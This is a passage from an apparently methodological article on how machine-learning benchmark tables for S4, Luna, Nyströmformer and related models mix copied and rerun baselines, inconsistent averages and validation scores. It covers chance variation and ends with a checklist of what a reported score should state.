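| Copied side by side in the S4 paper | 57.46 | 79.56 (Nyströmformer) | 22.10 |
| *Nyströmformer*, own runs | 79.35 | 79.56 (Nyströmformer) | 0.21 |
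| *Luna*, own runs | 79.14 | 79.56 (Luna-256) | 0.42 |

*Luna* attributes the difference to training length. The original instructions stop training on Retrieval after 5,000 steps, before the models had fully converged, so *Luna* trained for 20,000. This may not be the whole explanation, because *Nyströmformer* reports similar scores while following Tay and colleagues' hyperparameters. In the *Nyströmformer* rerun, three other efficient models also rose from 52–54% to about 79%. The low scores in the original Retrieval column are therefore weak evidence about attention.

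The mismatch also affects the averages. In the S4 paper's table, Nyströmformer leads the Transformer by an average of 3.8 points over six tasks, and Retrieval accounts for 3.7 of those points. In the Nyströmformer paper's own table, the average lead over five tasks is 0.2 points. The order also changes on Image, where Nyströmformer is 3.4 points ahead of the Transformer in its own paper's runs but 0.9 points behind the copied Transformer score.

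The Transformer in *Luna* averages 59.24% over five tasks, four points above BigBird, the best model in the original results. *Luna* reports both this score and the Transformer score copied from the original results, and adds an average that leaves out Retrieval. On that average, Luna-256 leads BigBird by 3.6 points instead of 6.9. This is better than replacing the old score, but the main average still compares Luna trained for 20,000 steps with ten models trained for 5,000.

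S4 still leads the Transformer when Luna's rerun is used as the baseline, but its lead falls from 33 points to 12 on Retrieval and from 32 to about 28 on the six-task average. The correction matters much more for the efficient Transformers, whose averages were only a few points apart.

Rerunning a baseline can also lower its score. In Nyströmformer's experiments, Reformer, another efficient Transformer, scored 19.05% on ListOps, compared with 37.27% in the original results. Every model and task in those experiments used the same small configuration, with two layers and 64 features, which may have suited some designs badly. A large difference between the copied and rerun scores is a reason to print both.

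### Old baselines and new components

*Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Converter, which replaces attention with a learned transform similar to the Fourier transform. Its LRA table still lists the old Transformer score of 57.46%, four years later, beside 79.56% for both Nyströmformer and Luna-256.

The table also contains an arithmetic error that affects its main conclusion. It lists an average of 58.91% for Paramixer, an earlier efficient Transformer, but the five scores in that row average 64.23%. Zhang and colleagues therefore name Luna-256, with 61.95%, as the second-best model and report that Converter leads by 14 points. With the correct average, Converter leads Paramixer by 11.7 points.

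Much of that lead may come from the two-layer GRU, a recurrent network, that Converter uses to encode positions, which has little to do with replacing attention. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the GRU for ordinary learned position codes, the five-task average fell from 75.9% to 65.6%, barely above Paramixer. Because they copied the baseline scores, the table can't show how much the Transformer would have gained from the same GRU.

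The choice of baselines matters too. All of them are Transformers and related efficient models. The table has no SSMs and omits MEGA, which averages about ten points more than Converter on the same five tasks.

On sCIFAR, S4's lead over the Transformer depends on how old the Transformer baseline is. S4 leads by 29 points if the table copies the Transformer's 62.2% from 2018, but by 12 if it uses the 79.41% that Amos and colleagues got by training from scratch in 2023.

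The LSTM has at least three published scores on this task: 58.8%, 63.0% and 66.4%. Trinh and colleagues measured the lowest in the same experiments that gave their r-LSTM 72.2%, so the extra reconstruction task added 13.4 points in that set-up. The S4 paper lists the r-LSTM beside the 63.0% score, which makes the gain look like 9.2 points. Against the 66.4% score, it would be 5.8 points. Only the 13.4-point gain compares models from the same study.

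When a score in the extended version of that table comes from a paper other than the one that introduced the model, Gu and colleagues cite both papers, so a reader can find out who ran the experiment.

### Two averages for S4

Even a model's own paper can report different scores in different versions. The updated S4 paper lists both of the model's LRA averages, 80.48% and 86.09%, in its appendix. It attributes the difference to minor hyperparameter changes, although these include making the model bidirectional.

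Gu and colleagues updated the main table but not all of the text around it, so people who quote the text will report different results from people who quote the table. The text still gives the average as 80.48% and Path-X accuracy as 88%, although the table now lists 96.35% for Path-X. The text also puts S4 within 0.8 perplexity of the Transformer on WikiText-103. That was true of the first model, which had a test perplexity of 21.28, but the retrained model in the table is within 0.44.

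The choice of which S4 result to cite can change which model ranks higher. DSS, an earlier diagonal SSM, averages 81.88%, which is 1.4 points above S4's first result and 4.2 points below its updated one. Liang and Li compare eSSM's 85.75% with the updated result and find the two models roughly equal. Compared with the first result, eSSM would have appeared more than five points better.

The S4 paper gives Luna-256 scores that are 0.3 to 1.2 points lower on all five tasks than those in *Luna*, possibly because they come from another version of *Luna*. Liang and Li use the lower scores and Zhang and colleagues use the higher ones, so papers now report different results for the same model.

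Gu and colleagues asked researchers to cite the 35-word speech results instead of the SC10 ones, but Liang and Li's main speech comparison copies the SC10 baselines and leaves the 35-word results to an appendix. This is not an error, because Liang and Li's new scores are also on SC10, but it repeats weak baselines such as Performer's 30.77%, which comes from a single run.

### Averages that cover different tasks

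For a model that fails Path-X, with the failure counted as 50%, the two usual LRA averages are related by

six-task average = (5 × five-task average + 50) / 6

Counting a failed Path-X as 50% in a six-task average pulls the averages of models that fail it towards 50 and shrinks the gap between any two of them by one sixth. Compared with its five-task average, the original Transformer falls from 54.39% to 53.66%, while local attention gains 0.65 points on its 46.06%. S4 rises from 84.03% to 86.09% because its Path-X score is higher than its average on the other five tasks.

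An average can count a missing Path-X result as 50% or leave the task out, as long as the whole column follows the same rule. Liang and Li's average column mixes the two. The Transformer's 53.66% includes an assumed 50% for Path-X, but the 77.59% for CDIL-CNN, a convolutional network, covers only the other five tasks. Both rows have a dash under Path-X, so the averages look comparable. If CDIL-CNN were also given 50% for Path-X, its average would be 73.00%, and its lead over the Transformer would be 19 points instead of 24.

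The two Pythia averages in Amos and colleagues' table have the same problem. As reported, they differ by 5.3 points in favor of pretraining on text, but the gain is 8.9 points when both are averaged over the same five tasks.

Recalculating averages also catches simpler mistakes. The Sinkhorn Transformer's five published scores average 51.48%, but *Luna* reports 51.39% and Zhang and colleagues report 51.29%. These errors hardly matter here, but both are larger than the 0.05-point difference between the two highest averages on the full suite.

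### Descriptions of the wrong dataset

The eSSM paper lists SC10's split sizes under the 35-word Speech Commands dataset, including 24,482 training clips. The three splits total 34,975 clips, the same number that Kidger and colleagues used, whereas the full version 2 dataset has 105,829.

The description implies about 700 training examples per word on SC35, but the real figure is about 2,400. It would also lead readers to overestimate the uncertainty of the results, since at 96% accuracy the standard error would be 0.27 points with 5,247 test clips but is 0.19 with the actual 11,005.

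The same paper's speech table lists the MFCC input as 784 steps long, but the scores it copies come from inputs of 161 steps, and 784 is the length of a flattened MNIST digit. Descriptions of the LRA's Text task also conflict. Amos and colleagues put its maximum length at 2,048 characters, while Liang and Li give 4,096. The discrepancy could be an error in one of the descriptions or a real difference in how much of each review the model receives, and only checking the code would show which.

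Differences in audio features are easier to miss because every row can list the same dataset. SpikCTU, from October 2026, lists some speech baselines that use 140 mel bins (frequency bands) and others that use 40. At the same frame rate, the 140-bin models receive 3.5 times as many numbers per second of speech. The scores are still useful, but a difference between them could come from the features as easily as from the network.

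### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose two papers do use the same data and the same averaging rule. A small difference may still be due to which examples happened to be in the test set. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has n examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

On SC10, an accuracy of 98.3% on 5,247 test clips has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points. S4's 98.32% corresponds to about 88 errors, and a competitor with 98.53% would make about 77. This 0.21-point lead is smaller than the standard error of a difference between two independent scores at this level, which is about 0.24 points, so these two scores alone are not a good reason to prefer either model.

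The comparison can be more precise when both models classify the same clips, because clips that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If b is the number of clips that only S4 gets wrong and c the number that only the competitor gets wrong, the difference is b − c = 11, with a standard error of about √(b + c). If the models share 50 errors, then b = 38 and c = 27, and the standard error is 8 clips, so the lead could easily be chance. If they share 70, then b = 18 and c = 7, and the lead is more than twice the standard error of 5 clips. The same two accuracies can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence. A published list of each model's predictions would show which, but a table of percentages doesn't.

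The choice of which S4 score to copy can also determine whether the gap between S4 and eSSM is larger than chance would explain. On raw SC10 recordings, eSSM scored 97.59%, which is 0.73 points below S4's published score, or about 2.6 standard errors of the difference. But SGConv's developers got only 97.98% when they reran S4 from its released code, and eSSM is 0.39 points below that, or 1.4 standard errors. With MFCC features, Liang and Li describe eSSM as better than S4, at 94.46% to 93.96%, a lead of about one standard error. The rerun gave S4 92.05%, which would make the lead 2.4 points and much harder to put down to chance.

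Training adds its own variation, because a new random seed changes the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. If s is the standard deviation between runs and k the number of runs averaged, a rough total is

√(p(1 − p) / n + s² / k)

For S4 on sCIFAR, with an accuracy of 91.8%, 10,000 test images and a standard deviation between runs of s = 0.43 points, this gives a standard error of 0.51 points for a single run and 0.37 for an average of three. More training runs can't reduce it below 0.27, because they don't add test images.

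Averaging over several runs, as *Luna* does with five, is much better than reporting one, but it doesn't help when the other row of the table is a single run, or the best of several, from a different paper. Many reported rankings depend on smaller differences than this. Liang and Li's claim to the best ListOps score, for example, depends on 62.20% against S5's 62.15%, a difference of one expression in 2,000.

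### Validation scores in place of test scores

Researchers use a validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The chosen model's validation score is then likely to be too high, because the choice favours models that did well on those examples by chance.

Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 98.3%, and their scores on SC10's 5,246 validation clips differ only by chance. The highest score will be about 98.6% on average, or 0.27 points too high. That error is larger than the gap between 98.32% and 98.53%. A separate test set removes this bias, provided that nobody uses it to choose among the versions.

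Mixing validation and test scores would reverse the comparison in S4's language-modelling results. The retrained model has a perplexity of 19.69 on the validation articles and 20.95 on the test articles, while the Transformer's test perplexity is 20.51. Lower is better, so a table that put S4's validation score beside the Transformer's test score would show S4 ahead, although it is behind on the test articles. Much of the 1.26-point difference between S4's two scores probably comes from the articles, because some text is easier to predict, so selecting the model by its validation score need not explain it.

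Validation scores are reasonable for comparing variants within one experiment, as in many of the tests of S4's starting values, but they are misleading when a later paper copies them into a column of test results.

### When a comparison across papers still works

Unfinished training made a difference of about 22 points on Retrieval, and using a newer Transformer made a difference of 17 on sCIFAR. A ten-point lead over a baseline that nobody has rerun recently is therefore weak evidence that a design is better. Discrepancies are smaller between well-tuned SSMs with published code, but they still reach about two points for S4 with MFCCs.

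Some gaps are much larger than these discrepancies. S4 scores 46 points higher than the original Transformer on LRA Image, and Gu and colleagues report that it beat the previous best result after one pass through the training data. Better training has since raised the Transformer's score substantially, but no plausible copying error could explain the original gap. The table is good evidence that S4 learned more from the labels than the Transformers of 2020 did, but it can't show why.

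Running all the models with the same code and settings is more reliable than combining scores from different papers. *LUNA* did this with the official LRA repository for every baseline except Skyformer, for which it used the developers' own code and training scripts. But if the official settings stop training too early, as the original 5,000-step limit on Retrieval did, every model in the table will be undertrained. The comparison may then be consistent without showing how well any of the designs can perform.

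### What a reported score should state

- **Data:** the dataset version, the number of classes, the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and for speech, whether any speaker appears in more than one of them.
- **Input:** the number of steps, the values per step, and any features, resampling or augmentation.
- **Model:** its size, and whether it is causal or bidirectional.
- **Training:** the number of steps, any pretraining, and how many settings the researchers tried for each model, including the baselines.
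- **Score:** whether it comes from the test or validation set, and how the researchers chose the model they tested.
- **Variation:** the number of test examples and training runs, whether the score is an average or the best run, and the standard deviation between runs.
- **Average:** which tasks it covers and what a failed task counts as.
- **Source:** for every baseline, whether it is a new run or a copy, and if it is a copy, which version of which paper it comes from.
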